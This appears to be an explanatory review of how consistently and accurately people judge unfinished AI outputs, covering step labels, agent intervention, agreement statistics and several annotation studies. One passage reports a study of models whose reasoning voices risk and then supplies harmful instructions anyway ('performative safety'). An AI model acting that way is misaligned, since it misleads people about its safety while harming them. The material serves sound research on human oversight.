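# The reliability of human judgments of incomplete AI outputs

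## What does it mean to judge an unfinished output, and how is reliability measured?

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, produce their output one piece at a time, and people often judge it before it is complete. For example, a contractor marks one line of a mathematical argument as right or wrong so that a company can use the mark to train a model. An office worker watching an AI agent fill in a form decides whether to let it continue, an agent being a model that can act through tools such as a web browser. The reliability of such judgments depends on how much they agree with one another and how often they are right.

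Suppose a user asks an agent to book a return flight to Lisbon and three nights in a hotel near a conference venue, for at most €600 in total. So far, the agent has bought a flight for €420, opened a hotel site and typed in the dates. Someone watching can judge whether the latest step is right (a step judgment), predict how the booking will turn out (a forecast), and decide whether to stop, correct or question the agent now (an intervention judgment).

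The answers can differ. Suppose the dates are correct but every hotel near the venue costs at least €100 a night. The step is right, but the booking will exceed the budget. Suppose instead that rooms cost €60 and the agent has typed 12 June when the user wanted 21 June. The step is wrong, but the site shows a summary before payment, and the agent has checked such summaries against the request on every earlier purchase. It will probably catch the mistake, so the watcher can reasonably let it continue. Now suppose the agent has reached the payment button for a non-refundable room. Everything looks in order, and the watcher puts the chance of a mistake at one in ten. Pausing to check still makes sense, because looking at the page takes a few seconds and a wrong booking costs €180.

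An intervention judgment therefore depends on things the other two leave out, such as what is lost by interrupting and whether anyone can undo the action. In *AgentProcessBench*, a collection of human-labelled agent records, Fan, Ye and colleagues (2026) point out that a model can often backtrack from an error in mathematics, while an agent that has sent the wrong email or deleted a file often cannot undo it. The judgment also depends on timing, which *StepSafe* (2026), a project on training automatic monitors for agents, builds into its labels. The right response is "continue" until the first observable sign of trouble, "ask" from that sign until the agent crosses into unsafe conduct, and "stop" from there through the last action that someone could still prevent. A warning after that point earns no credit.

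### Prefixes, steps and trajectories

A prefix is the part of an output from its start to some cut-off point. A model's chain of thought is the written reasoning it produces before its final response. For such reasoning, *The Weakest Link Tells It All* (2026) writes the prefix at step t as (q, s₁, …, s_t), where q is the question and s₁, …, s_T are the steps of the full answer. A step is a unit of the output that a judge assesses on its own, and its size varies from study to study. In *A Chain-of-Thought Is as Strong as Its Weakest Link*, Jacovi, Bitton and colleagues (2024) treat each sentence as a step, which is a claim that the model generated given the sentences before it. For agents, *Counsel* (2026) counts each call to a model or a tool as a step. An agent's trajectory is the full record of its reasoning, actions and results on one task.

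Researchers also define a correct step differently. Jacovi and colleagues count a logical step as correct if it follows from the steps before it, and annotators judging the logic assume that outside facts are true. In their example, a chain of reasoning gives Texas a slightly larger population than California and concludes that Texas is bigger. The inference counts as correct even though the figure for Texas is wrong, because a separate label covers factual accuracy. In *Let's Verify Step by Step*, an OpenAI project on mathematical reasoning, Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023) also considered progress. Their instructions reserve "positive" for steps that are correct, easy to verify and move the solution forward. A correct step that does not advance the solution is "neutral", and everything else is "negative".

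Some definitions of a correct step require some prediction about later steps. In *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022) asked annotators at DeepMind to find the first major mistake in a solution. A step counted as a major mistake if it contained incorrect information or if the model would have to undo it before it could reach the correct solution. To apply the second criterion, an annotator has to consider how the solution could continue from that step. Fan and colleagues label agent steps +1 for effective, 0 for neutral or exploratory and −1 for harmful. They observe that the value of a neutral step often becomes clear only later, for instance when the agent does or does not use the page it looked up.

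Definitions also differ on how to judge the steps that follow an error. *The Weakest Link Tells It All* treats every extension of an erroneous prefix as erroneous, so if step 3 is wrong, every prefix that includes it is wrong too. Jacovi and colleagues leave the logical correctness of later logical steps undefined. Under Fan and colleagues' rule, an error spreads to the steps that depend on it until the agent explicitly corrects it or moves to an unrelated subtask. If the booking agent mistypes the date and then fixes it, the fix earns a +1 under this rule, but under the rule in *The Weakest Link Tells It All* it would still be part of an erroneous prefix. A first-error label names only the earliest wrong step, so it doesn't require a decision about how to judge later ones.

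Forecasts are easier to define. A forecaster estimates the success probability of the prefix, which is the share of its possible continuations that end well. *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) distinguishes models that evaluate whether the current step is correct from models that estimate the potential to reach a correct answer later. A person's step judgments and forecasts differ in the same way.

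Developers collect step judgments mainly for training. Process supervision trains a model on judgments of its steps, while outcome supervision uses judgments of its final result. Process supervision can catch errors that outcome supervision misses. In arithmetic, for example, two mistakes can cancel out and produce a right answer, and a check of the final answer rewards that solution in full. Developers can also use step labels to train a process reward model, a second model that scores steps in place of a person. People make intervention judgments during live review, when they check an agent as it works and can stop or correct it.

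### Seeing the prefix and seeing the whole

A person who watches the booking on a screen and a person who reads the log the next morning may judge the same action with different evidence. The watcher has a prefix-only view and can't see anything after the action, because it hasn't happened yet. The log's reader has a whole-output view and knows how the booking ended.

Labellers who produce training data usually work in conditions closer to reading a finished log than to live review. Uesato and colleagues gave their annotators the problem, a reference solution and the model's whole solution. Fan and colleagues supplied complete trajectories and, as auxiliary material, official solutions and labels proposed by three language models. Lightman and colleagues gave labellers the correct final answer to help them clear up their own misunderstandings, but withheld reference solutions to avoid biasing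 them towards one route. In a small early phase of that project, labellers assessed several candidate next steps, and the solution then continued from an acceptable one. These labellers couldn't see how the solution would end, but they knew the correct answer. A study that hides later steps therefore doesn't necessarily reproduce the conditions of live review, because its labellers may still know the answer.

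The correct answer helps labellers find errors because it can show that there is one to find. If a ten-line solution arrives at 12 and the key gives 14, the labeller knows before reading the solution that one of its lines is wrong, and can keep looking until they find it. A person who stops at line 4 without a key has no such warning. A full reference solution helps more, since the labeller can compare it with the model's lines and look for where they differ.

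Seeing the ending helps a judge understand what an earlier step was for. *Actor, Judge, or Teacher?* (2026) compares a prefix view with a hindsight view of the same agent actions. In one household task, an agent has to heat a mug but puts it in place before heating it. This can look like progress from the prefix, and only the later steps show that heating had to come first. The judges in the paper are models, but a human judge with the same prefix would lack the same information.

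Some steps need this help more than others. *The Tasteful Agent* (2026), a study of choices in long tasks, grades decision points by how far ahead an observer would have to see before the correct option became clearly justified. Its scale runs from choices that the prefix already settles to choices that only substantial further work, or the final result, can settle. A sign error in algebra would fall near the first end of such a scale. The decision to buy the flight before looking at hotels could fall anywhere on it, depending on what the agent could have known about prices.

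Knowing how a task ended may make a decision easier to judge, but the reader may then be judging something other than the decision itself. Hindsight bias is the tendency to see an event as more predictable once one knows that it happened. The psychologist Baruch Fischhoff called it the "knew-it-all-along" effect, according to *When common cognitive biases impact debriefing conversations*, a review from medical simulation training. *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality* describes a related tendency, outcome bias, in which people rate the same decision more favourably when it happened to turn out well. A log reader who knows that the hotels cost €100 a night will probably call the €420 flight a blunder. That verdict is fair if the agent could have looked up hotel prices first, since the ending only drew attention to a real fault, but if the prices jumped an hour after the purchase,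 the reader is blaming the agent for bad luck. A line of algebra hardly raises this problem, since nothing that happens later can make it true or false.

Most published step labels come from people who could see the finished output, and often the correct answer too. The labels are therefore weaker evidence about judgments of unfinished work than the term "step-level" suggests, and they probably make people look better at judging unfinished work than they are.

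### Agreement and accuracy

*Aligning Intraobserver Agreement by Transitivity* (2020) lists Klaus Krippendorff's three types of reliability as stability, reproducibility and accuracy. Stability means that one person gives the same labels on a second occasion, reproducibility means that different people give the same labels, and accuracy means that the labels match a standard. Only accuracy bears directly on whether a label is right, and it is the hardest to measure because someone has to supply the standard.

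Researchers may compare a judgment about a step in a proof with a formal check or a careful expert's judgment. They compare a forecast with what happens, but a single outcome is weak evidence, since someone who gives an agent a 70% chance of completing a booking isn't necessarily wrong if it fails. To get more evidence, researchers can let the model continue many times from the same prefix and count the successes. Judgments about when to intervene are harder to check because a watcher who stops the agent never finds out whether it would have caught its own mistake. The standard has to come from a replay or from someone's opinion about what would have happened.

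Annotators can agree perfectly and still be wrong if they share a bias or misconception, as *Modernizing Ground Truth* (Thomas, Borchers and colleagues, 2026) argues for educational data. If everyone codes "student engagement" as raised hands, the labels match but miss students who are quiet and attentive. Similarly, two labellers who both believe that multiplying an inequality by a negative number preserves its direction will both accept a line that makes this mistake.

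Accuracy also doesn't guarantee agreement about which steps contain errors. Suppose 100 steps contain five real errors. One labeller flags two of them and two sound steps. A second labeller flags two other real errors and two other sound steps. Each labels 95 of the 100 steps correctly, yet they flag no step in common. Such disagreement proves that someone is wrong only if each step has one right label. *Counting on Consensus* (James, 2026), a guide to agreement measures for language data, stresses that low agreement can also reflect real ambiguity in the material.

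### Kappa and the other measures

The simplest measure of agreement is the share of items that two people label the same way. This measure is misleading when one label is much more common than the other, as "correct" usually is for the steps of a competent model.

| | Rater B: error | Rater B: correct | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rater A: error | 5 | 5 | 10 |
| Rater A: correct | 5 | 85 | 90 |
| Total | 10 | 90 | 100 |

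They agree on 5 + 85 = 90 steps, or 90%. But two people who each flagged a random tenth of the steps without reading them would also agree most of the time. Both would flag a given step with probability 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01, and both would pass it with probability 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81, which makes 82% agreement by chance. Cohen's kappa measures how much of the remaining room the raters have filled:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

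κ = (0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) = 0.08 / 0.18 ≈ 0.44

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means agreement at chance level, and negative values mean less agreement than chance. Vanbelle, Hernandez Engelhart and Blix (2025), in *Measuring Agreement in Diagnostics*, a guide for medical researchers, find kappa easier to interpret in terms of disagreement. These raters disagree on 10% of steps where chance would give 18%, so they disagree slightly more than half as often as they would if they labelled at random. The two labellers who were each right 95% of the time agree on more steps, 92%, but have a lower kappa, about −0.04.

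A kappa value is easy to overinterpret on its own. If half the steps were errors, with 45 flagged by both raters, 45 by neither and 5 by each alone, agreement would again be 90%, but chance agreement would fall to 50% and kappa would rise to 0.80. James uses the term "kappa paradox" for cases where raw agreement is high but kappa is low. Kappa also depends on how chance is defined. Vanbelle and colleagues describe a version in which chance agreement is what raters would reach by each tossing a fair coin, and it gives 0.80 instead of 0.44 on the original table. Sampling error adds uncertainty, since with 100 independent steps the 95% confidence interval around 0.44 runs from roughly 0.16 to 0.73. One common scale calls values between 0.41 and 0.60 "moderate", but James notes that such thresholds are not universally accepted.

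Two related measures cover cases that kappa cannot. Fleiss' kappa handles more than two raters by averaging agreement over all pairs of them and computing chance agreement from the overall frequency of each label. Krippendorff's alpha compares observed with expected disagreement. It works with missing labels and can treat a disagreement between −1 and +1 as worse than one between 0 and +1.

F1 ignores the steps that both raters passed and measures overlap on the ones they flagged. It is twice the number of shared flags divided by the total number of flags, here 2 × 5 / (10 + 10) = 0.50. When one list is an answer key, F1 combines the share of the rater's flags that are right with the share of real errors that the rater found. The 0.50 is a better measure than the 90% of whether people find the same mistakes.

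First-error labels need extra care because measured agreement depends on how they are counted. Suppose one labeller names step 4 of a ten-step proof as the first mistake and another names step 5. Their exact agreement is zero. But if a researcher converts each choice into ten labels, "correct" before the named step and "incorrect" from it onwards, the two sets match on nine steps out of ten. The agreement then looks excellent, although each labeller made only one decision.

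A test-retest study gives the same person the same items again after a delay, which provides a baseline for interpreting disagreement between people. If a labeller reverses 15% of their own verdicts, a similar rate of disagreement between two labellers need not mean that they hold different standards. The method is slow and expensive, and *Aligning Intraobserver Agreement by Transitivity* cites Krippendorff's warning that carelessness, distraction and standards that slip with fatigue can distort the comparison. When the outputs are unfinished, the endings must also stay hidden until the second round is over, because a labeller who has seen the ending is making a different judgment.

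## How consistently do people judge the steps of written reasoning?

People usually agree on whether a piece of reasoning contains a mistake, but they often disagree about where it is. In *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026), Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues had six annotators label the same 18 physics solutions written by language models. The questions came from Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard problems. The lead author prepared nine worked examples and a training video for the annotators. On average, two annotators agreed 93.0% of the time on whether the final answer was correct and 85.9% of the time on whether the solution contained an error. They named the same first wrong step only 43.4% of the time, or 64.3% if a neighbouring step counts as a match.

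The annotators also rated each solution's coherence and named the type of error. They gave the same coherence rating in 92.2% of cases, and three-quarters of the error types fell into two categories, so the researchers dropped both tasks from the main study. The pilot's 18 solutions answered only six questions, so a single odd question could have shifted any of these percentages. Larger studies show the same gap between noticing an error and locating it.

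### Why noticing an error is easier than locating it

Two people can agree that a solution contains an error without having found the same one. Suppose a ten-step solution goes wrong at step 3 and again, independently, at step 7. If one labeller spots only the first error and another spots only the second, they agree that the solution contains an error but name different first wrong steps. To name the first wrong step correctly, a labeller must also judge every earlier step correctly, so a single oversight can change the label.

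The final answer can also reveal that a solution contains an error. In their main study, Yeadon and colleagues worked with 237 solutions, of which 83 had a wrong answer and 24 had a right answer but a faulty step. They calculated that flagging every solution with a wrong answer, while ignoring the reasoning, would catch 78% of the faulty solutions and pass all the sound ones, although it would not locate any errors. Two labellers who know the right answer can therefore agree on most solutions before checking any steps.

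Chance also explains part of the gap, because "Is there an error?" has two possible answers and "Which step?" has as many as there are steps. The 64.3% is weak evidence that people nearly agree, because accepting neighbouring steps makes agreement by chance more likely. Two people who each pick a step at random from a ten-step solution will pick the same one 10% of the time and be within one step of each other 28% of the time. When Yeadon and colleagues tested AI models on the same task, accepting neighbouring steps raised the score expected from random placement by more than it raised the models' actual scores.

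In the main study, physicists labelled 174 of the 237 solutions, and two AI models labelled all of them through a structured debate. For the solutions that both groups labelled, the physicists and the models agreed 79.3% of the time on whether there was an error. When both named a step, they named the same one 51.4% of the time, compared with 15.1% for random placement.

Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2024) found a similar pattern in *PROCESSBENCH* among people with doctoral-level training in mathematics. Their benchmark contains 3,400 model-written solutions to problems ranging from grade school to Olympiad level. Annotators identified the earliest wrong step or declared the whole solution correct. On the grade-school problems, the first three annotators were unanimous on 95.9% of the solutions whose final label was "correct", but on only 66.7% of those whose final label was an error. On problems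 from the competition set Omni-MATH, which had the least agreement, the figures were 80.1% and 47.8%.

### What happens to the contested items

These percentages cover only the solutions that Zheng and colleagues kept. They started with three annotators per solution and added up to two more, one at a time, until three gave the same label. They discarded any solution on which no three annotators agreed. They lost about 30% of the solutions during annotation, nearly all for this reason.

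Annotators appear much more consistent because the researchers discarded solutions that lacked agreement. Across the whole published benchmark, the first three annotators were unanimous on about 66% of solutions. Adding back the discarded solutions, on which they were not unanimous, lowers the share to about 46%. The lower figure is more relevant to someone who labels a new solution alone, because nobody has yet removed the hard cases.

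Discarding contested items is reasonable for a benchmark meant to have clear answers. But agreement was lowest on faulty solutions to hard problems, so discarding probably removed many of them, and developers would most want to know how reliable human labels are in those cases.

A lower discard rate doesn't necessarily mean that people agreed more. In *LSR-BEN*, Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026) asked three annotators with bachelor's degrees to find the first wrong step in solutions to science and logic problems, and discarded only about 15% of the solutions. But annotators could skip any solution they didn't know enough to judge. When the three disagreed, they had two rounds in which they saw each other's labels and reasons and could revise their own. The researchers dropped a solution for disagreement only if all three labels still differed after those rounds.

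Sun and colleagues report that their three annotators were unanimous on 76.4% of the solutions kept in the benchmark overall, but the figures for its nine subjects average nearer 81%. Both numbers include disputes that the annotators settled by discussion, so neither can be compared directly with the unanimity of Zheng and colleagues' first three annotators, who worked independently. Discussion may well improve the labels, since one annotator can point out a mistake that the others missed. But it can also lead people to give way to a confident colleague, and the final count doesn't distinguish between these cases.

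Jacovi and colleagues collected five labels for each judgment and set aside any chain of reasoning with at least one step on which no label had three votes. They published these chains, 18% of the total, separately with all five labels so that other researchers can study the disagreements. The excluded chains averaged 5.1 steps and the rest averaged 3.4, as one would expect when a single such step is enough to exclude a chain. The same rule would exclude far more of the long reasoning that newer models produce. If each step had a one-in-twenty chance of lacking a majority label, independently of the others, the rule would keep 86% of three-step chains but only 8% of fifty-step chains.

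Yeadon and colleagues instead had the lead author settle the disputes, without seeing which side had proposed which label. The lead author decided 42 of the 237 final labels, including 16 of the 24 for solutions with a right answer and a faulty step. This method gives every solution a label, but the label alone doesn't show how contested it was.

### Agreement on other questions about a step

Jacovi and colleagues had annotators from a pool of 13 label every step in short answers to general-knowledge questions, rather than find only the first error. In one task, annotators saw the whole chain and judged whether each logical step followed from the earlier ones. In the other, they judged whether a Wikipedia paragraph fully supported, partially supported, contradicted or did not support a factual step. Krippendorff's alpha was 0.46 for logic and 0.49 for support, so the annotators disagreed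 about half as often as they would have by chance.

*GRACE* (Pham, Le and Luu, 2026) reports much higher agreement on a question that resembles the second task. Annotators worked in pairs and judged whether each step was faithful to a source text. Kappa was 0.82 for these judgments and 0.75 for the type of error. The material should have been difficult, since the researchers had chosen reasoning on which several AI judges disagreed.

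The design of the task probably explains much of the difference. The annotators in *GRACE* chose between "faithful" and "unfaithful", whereas Jacovi and colleagues' annotators also had to decide what counted as partial support. Jacovi and colleagues linked 24% of the contested support judgments to the definitions of the labels and 26% to world knowledge or general inference. For example, if a paragraph gives an organisation's initials and the step gives its full name, annotators have to decide whether they may assume that both refer to the same organisation. The models in *GRACE* had also reasoned from the same text that the annotators later saw, while Jacovi and colleagues retrieved their paragraphs after the reasoning was written. Pham and colleagues' annotators first decided whether each piece of reasoning suited the task, which may have removed some awkward cases before labelling.

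Other researchers have people judge what a step is for. In *AlphaDiana* (2026), Zhou, Li and colleagues had three people sort 60 pieces of AI agents' reasoning into six roles, including planning, reasoning and verification. The annotators, who saw the surrounding text, agreed 63.2% of the time on average, with a kappa of 0.47. They might disagree about a sentence such as "Let me see whether 12 also satisfies the second equation", which could be a plan to check something or the beginning of the check.

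In a second study in *AlphaDiana*, two annotators looked for 17 kinds of error in 42 agent records. They agreed on 86.8% of their decisions, but kappa was again 0.47. Most records do not contain most kinds of error, so chance agreement was about 75%, compared with about 31% for the six roles. F1 for the reported errors was 0.55.

Measured agreement can depend as much on the rule for counting a match as on the labels. In *MR-ALIGN* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2025), two PhD students gave each of 775 reasoning steps one or two of 15 role labels. They chose exactly the same labels for 51.3% of the steps. Agreement rises to 83.4% if one student's choice only has to contain the other's, so many of the disagreements were about whether a step deserved a second label. The paper reports a kappa of 0.83 for this looser rule, but that value assumes chance agreement of only about 1%. This seems too low,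 because "retrieval" alone made up a quarter of the labels that AI models assigned in the project's training data.

The highest agreement on roles comes from *HarmThoughts* (Kakkar, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a study of reasoning in which models go along with harmful requests. Two groups of four annotators gave each sentence one of 16 labels, such as "persona adoption" or "risk acknowledgement", and Fleiss' kappa was 0.74 in one group and 0.80 in the other. These annotators had passed a test on telling similar labels apart, which four of the twelve candidates failed. The researchers had developed the labels on 691 sentences from 13 records, and the annotators labelled the same number of each. If these were the same sentences, the definitions already fitted their difficult cases, and agreement on new text could be lower. The two kappas cover only the 691 sentences that people labelled, while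 an AI model labelled the full set of almost 57,000.

| Study | Labellers | In view | Question | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yeadon and colleagues, pilot | Six trained annotators | Whole solution | Any error? First wrong step? | 85.9%; 43.4% |
| Zheng and colleagues | Three to five people with doctoral-level mathematics | Whole solution, reference solution and answer | First wrong step? | First three unanimous on about 66% of kept solutions |
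| Sun and colleagues | Three people with bachelor's degrees | Whole solution | First wrong step? | Unanimous on 76.4% of kept solutions, after discussion |
| Jacovi and colleagues | Five from a pool of 13 | Whole chain for logic; step and evidence for support | Does the step follow? Does the evidence support it? | Alpha 0.46; 0.49 |
| Pham and colleagues | Two pairs with bachelor's degrees | Source text and reasoning steps | Faithful to the source? Type of error? | Kappa 0.82; 0.75 |
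| Kakkar and colleagues | Two groups of four, chosen by a test | Full reasoning records | Which of 16 roles? | Fleiss' kappa 0.74; 0.80 |
| Zhou and colleagues | Three people for roles, two for errors | Surrounding text; full agent records | Which of six roles? Which of 17 errors? | Kappa 0.47; 0.47 |
| Wang and colleagues | Two PhD students | Steps from 100 reasoning records | Which one or two of 15 roles? | 51.3% exact; 83.4% if one choice contains the other |

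The table suggests that people agree most when they have few labels to choose from and the evidence is in front of them, or when they have practised on a detailed set of definitions. It does not rank the labellers by skill, because the studies differ in their material, measures and number of labels.

### Why labellers disagree, and what clearer rules can fix

Clearer labelling rules can settle disagreements between labellers who see the same thing but classify it differently, but not disagreements that arise because one labeller missed an error or did not know enough to recognise it.

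Exploratory reasoning was the largest source of disagreement when Yeadon and colleagues discussed their pilot, but a rule can settle it. A model may write "Try x = 3. That gives 10, but we need 12, so x is not 3." One labeller may mark the failed attempt as a mistake, while another considers it a sensible test. The researchers decided that trying and abandoning an approach is not an error, but making a false statement along the way is. If x = 3 actually gives 12, the step is wrong, even if the model later finds the right answer.

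Labellers also need a rule for claims that are true but unjustified. Suppose a proof states that n² + n is always even and gives no reason. Yeadon and colleagues don't count a missing justification as an error by itself. Zheng and colleagues count it if it affects the validity of the solution, so the labeller has to decide how much the proof depends on the missing justification.

*LeanPRM* (Lafuente-Mercado, Rahman and colleagues, 2026) uses a stricter test and no human labellers. An AI model writes each step of a proof in both ordinary language and formal code, and Lean, a program that checks formal proofs, tests the code. If the code for a step fails because it assumes something it should have proved, that step and all later ones are labelled "incorrect". The paper points out that its labels can therefore differ from those in ProcessBench on steps that are true but poorly justified.

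People or programs that follow any one of these conventions could agree perfectly with each other, yet produce a dataset that contradicts those built on the other conventions. A project can resolve disagreement among its labellers by choosing one convention, but anyone who combines datasets has to check whether "incorrect" means the same thing in each. Strict checking also introduces errors. When another AI model audited 30 steps that Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues had classed as unjustified assumptions, it labelled 13 correct and justified. The researchers attribute such cases mostly to formal code that failed although the mathematics was sound.

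Inherited errors raise a similar problem, for instance when valid algebra follows from a wrong value of x. Labeling only the first error avoids this problem. Jacovi and colleagues instead left the logic of steps after an invalid one undefined, but their annotators still disagreed. An invalid inference in an earlier step played a part in 29% of the logic steps they contested. The rule works only when annotators agree that the earlier step was invalid.

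Even instructions to mark the first error need to specify whether "first" means the earliest mistake or the one that made the answer wrong. Yeadon and colleagues gave their annotators an example in which a body falls from height R, but step 2 of the solution gives the height as 2R. Step 7 then makes an unrelated mistake that determines the final number. The correct label is step 2, although a labeller who works backwards from the wrong answer would probably stop at step 7. DeepMind's 2022 instruction to find the first "major" mistake leaves more room for this kind of disagreement because labellers have to judge how much a mistake matters.

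Rules help less with disagreements that arise from how a solution is divided into steps. The labellers in these studies did not draw the boundaries themselves, but a step can still contain several claims or only part of one. Suppose that in a solution to a problem involving friction, step 4 is "We use conservation of mechanical energy" and step 5 is the equation. One labeller might mark step 4 as the first error and another step 5, although both have found the same mistake. Yeadon and colleagues observe that adjacent steps were often both defensible as the first error. Their rule is to choose the earliest step that commits to a false claim, but labellers still have to decide whether announcing a method counts as a commitment.

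Some models split a single thought over several short paragraphs, and others put a whole argument into one. To make the steps more even, Zheng and colleagues had a language model re-divide the solutions before annotation began, as did Sun and colleagues. Sun and colleagues checked 360 of the re-divided solutions by hand and found fewer logically incomplete steps. Neither team reports whether people agreed more often on the re-divided solutions than on the originals.

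Lack of expertise is harder to fix. ProcessBench's annotators only had to check solutions, but on competition problems they hesitated when they were unsure of the right approach, and their work became slower and less accurate, so Zheng and colleagues gave them reference solutions. In the logic task of Jacovi and colleagues, calculations or units played a part in 42% of the contested steps. Jacovi and colleagues expect better instructions to help with the use of world knowledge and the distinctions between labels, but for disputes about content they suggest recruiting people who know the subject.

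Expertise also has limits, because some questions have no single right answer. One physics question about metal fatigue required a value for the maximum number of load cycles. The answer key assumed ten million, but one million is an equally standard choice, so a model that chose one million would get the "wrong" answer through sound reasoning. Yeadon and colleagues removed 11 of their 90 questions during labelling for this and similar reasons.

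It is unclear how much agreement improves when people are given better rules. After the pilot, Yeadon and colleagues' physicists used the rule about exploration, and their labels matched the AI models' on the exact step 51.4% of the time. The pilot's 43.4% measured agreement between people, on different solutions, so the difference between the two figures doesn't show the rule's effect. A direct test would give the same solutions to two similar groups, one with the rule and one without it.

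### What the labellers could see

None of these studies reports hiding later steps from its human labellers, so their results describe how people judge the parts of a finished output. Some labels are even defined partly by the later text. Kakkar and colleagues give the example of a model that writes "This activity is illegal and could result in prosecution". The sentence counts as "risk acknowledgement", a safe behaviour, if a refusal follows, but as "performative safety", a harmful one, if harmful instructions follow. Someone who had read only up to that sentence could not know which label was right, so the high agreement in this study does not carry over to live review.

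Only one test in this group of studies hid the later steps from the judges, and those judges were AI models. Yeadon and colleagues had eight models check the physics solutions, once with the whole solution in view and once step by step with the later steps hidden. With the later steps hidden, the models located the exact error in 19.6% of faulty solutions, compared with 26.1% when they saw the whole solution. They missed the error entirely in 42.2%, compared with 38.3%. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of hiding the later steps, because the models also had to make a separate decision at every step, which gave them more opportunities for false alarms. Yeadon and colleagues treat the result as a sign that checking unfinished reasoning can be harder, not as a measure of how much harder.

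Another of their experiments is relevant to labellers who have an answer key. The researchers took 82 solutions with a wrong final answer and told seven AI models that this answer was correct. The models reported errors in a share of solutions 66 percentage points lower than with the true key. When a model had located the exact error without a key, it accepted the solution over half the time with the false key. The researchers also gave the models a false key for 50 sound solutions. Reports of errors rose by 58 points, and 83% of the new reports placed the error in a reasoning step instead of the final answer.

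Nobody in these studies tried the same swap on people, who may be less easily misled. But answer keys do contain mistakes. Of the 99 physics questions that Yeadon and colleagues reviewed closely, 16 had a reference answer that was wrong or made no physical sense. Labellers given the same faulty key all have a reason to look for an error in a correct solution, and if they pick the same step, their agreement will look like evidence that the step is wrong.

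## Do people judge a response differently when they have read only part of it?

Reading only part of a response probably changes how people judge it, but few researchers seem to have tested this directly. Judgments vary a lot even when people can read the whole response, so any such test has to allow for that variation.

In *Tracing How Annotators Think* (2025), de Langis, Walker and colleagues asked 300 crowd workers to choose the more helpful of two chatbot responses. Three workers judged each of 1,000 pairs, and their agreement, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, was 0.25. If workers chose each side about equally often, two workers would pick the same response about 63% of the time at that level of agreement, compared with 50% if they chose at random.

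People also disagree with their own earlier judgments. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), a study of chatbots that remember personal details, participants compared responses to questions from their own ChatGPT histories. Three days later, ten of them repeated a total of 75 comparisons without seeing their first choices. They preferred the same response 68.0% of the time, with a switch to "about the same" counted as a change. The figure was 73.9% when they had first called the response "much better" and 58.6% when they had called it "slightly better". These percentages are imprecise because, even if the 75 comparisons were independent, the 95% confidence interval around the 68% would run from roughly 57% to 79%.

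An experiment with incomplete responses needs a comparison group that reads the full responses both times, because 32% of choices changed in the memory study even though nothing was hidden. If a researcher showed people the first half of two responses, later showed them the full versions, and found that 35% of choices changed, the missing text might explain little of that change.

### How much of a complete response people read

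De Langis and colleagues also recorded what their participants read, in a dataset called PreferRead. They blurred all the text on the screen, and participants moved the mouse over it to reveal a little at a time. A word counted as read if the pointer stayed on it for at least 160 milliseconds. By this measure, participants read 55% of the words in the responses and 59% of those in the prompt. They may not have ignored the rest, because readers pass over words such as "the" too quickly for the measure to count them.

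Participants rarely skipped words at the start of a response, but they skipped more as it went on, especially in the response they rejected. On average they skipped 21.71 words in rejected responses and 15.63 in chosen ones, although the rejected responses were slightly shorter. The paper gives these averages in words, but by the 160-millisecond measure participants would have missed about 60 words per response, so the averages must use a narrower definition of skipping or a different unit.

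de Langis and colleagues suspect that people often recognise the weaker response early and stop reading it. Participants also returned to the response they chose more often than to the one they rejected, in 38.4% of cases compared with 25.4%. A response with a poor opening and an excellent ending is therefore at a disadvantage, since readers are less likely to finish it or to give it a second look.

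Many judgments of "complete" responses are therefore at least partly judgments of their openings. The mouse may exaggerate the effect, because it slows people down and keeps them from glancing ahead. But the responses averaged only about 136 words, and people may skip more of a longer one.

Qi, Qiu and colleagues (2025), in *Shallow Preference Signals*, found a related pattern when they used shortened responses to train reward models, which learn to predict which of two responses people prefer. With one dataset, a model trained on the first 40% of each response picked the better response in 76.4% of test pairs, compared with 75.9% for a model trained on the full text. With a dataset of responses written and ranked by people, the figures were 69.9% and 70.1%. Although the overall scores in the first comparison were similar, accuracy on ordinary chat fell from 80.7% to 70.4% with shortened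 training responses, while accuracy on reasoning rose from 70.4% to 81.0%.

Openings evidently contain much of the information a model needs to predict preferences. But labellers may still have read and used the endings. A response that starts well often ends well too, so a model could still predict their choice from the opening alone.

### Why equal agreement does not show that nothing was missed

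Participants who skipped more words did not clearly disagree with each other more often. In PreferRead, pairs of participants who agreed had read 58% of the words on average, and pairs who disagreed had read 57%, a difference that was not statistically significant. De Langis and colleagues conclude that skimming does not necessarily harm label quality, although they warn that people may sometimes overlook relevant information.

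Several readers can miss the same thing, just as they can share a misconception. For example, a user might ask how to make garlic oil. One response opens with a clear recipe but ends by recommending a month of storage on the kitchen shelf, which risks botulism. The other opens clumsily but tells the user to refrigerate the oil and finish it within days. Three people who stop halfway will probably all choose the dangerous recipe, and we couldn't detect the problem from their agreement or from a record of how many words each of them read.

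Participants also chose when to stop reading. They may have stopped early when one response was obviously better and read on when the choice was hard. Agreement would then be high on easy pairs even though participants read little of them, which could hide any harm from skipping. This explanation fits the study's finding that participants who disagreed had read more slowly (338 milliseconds per word compared with 315) and switched between the two responses more often. A researcher would have to randomly assign how much each person sees to separate the effect of missing text from the effect of a difficult choice.

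Few experiments appear to have tested whether human raters judge a response differently when they have read only part of it. Researchers have more often tested AI judges, sometimes on a different question. In *Judging the Judges* (2026), five AI models compared complete responses with truncated versions and preferred the complete one in 88–100% of 25 pairs. The models saw both versions, so the test measured whether they preferred the complete text, not how they would have judged the truncated version alone. Three of the five also tended to prefer responses padded with filler, so a preference for length may explain part of the result.

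### Sentences and documents in machine translation

The closest established evidence about people comes from machine translation. In 2018, Microsoft announced that its system had reached "human parity" in translating Chinese news into English, meaning that raters' scores for human and machine translations did not differ significantly. The raters judged one sentence at a time. *Attaining the Unattainable?* (2018) reassesses the claim and lists three problems with the evaluation: the lack of context around each sentence, the raters' competence in translation, and the original language of some of the texts.

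Läubli, Sennrich and Volk (2018), in *Has Machine Translation Achieved Human Parity?*, tested how context affects professional translators' judgments. The translators compared Microsoft's machine translations with human ones, sometimes as isolated sentences in random order and sometimes as whole articles. One group saw the Chinese source and judged which translation conveyed its meaning better, while another saw only the translations and judged which was better English.

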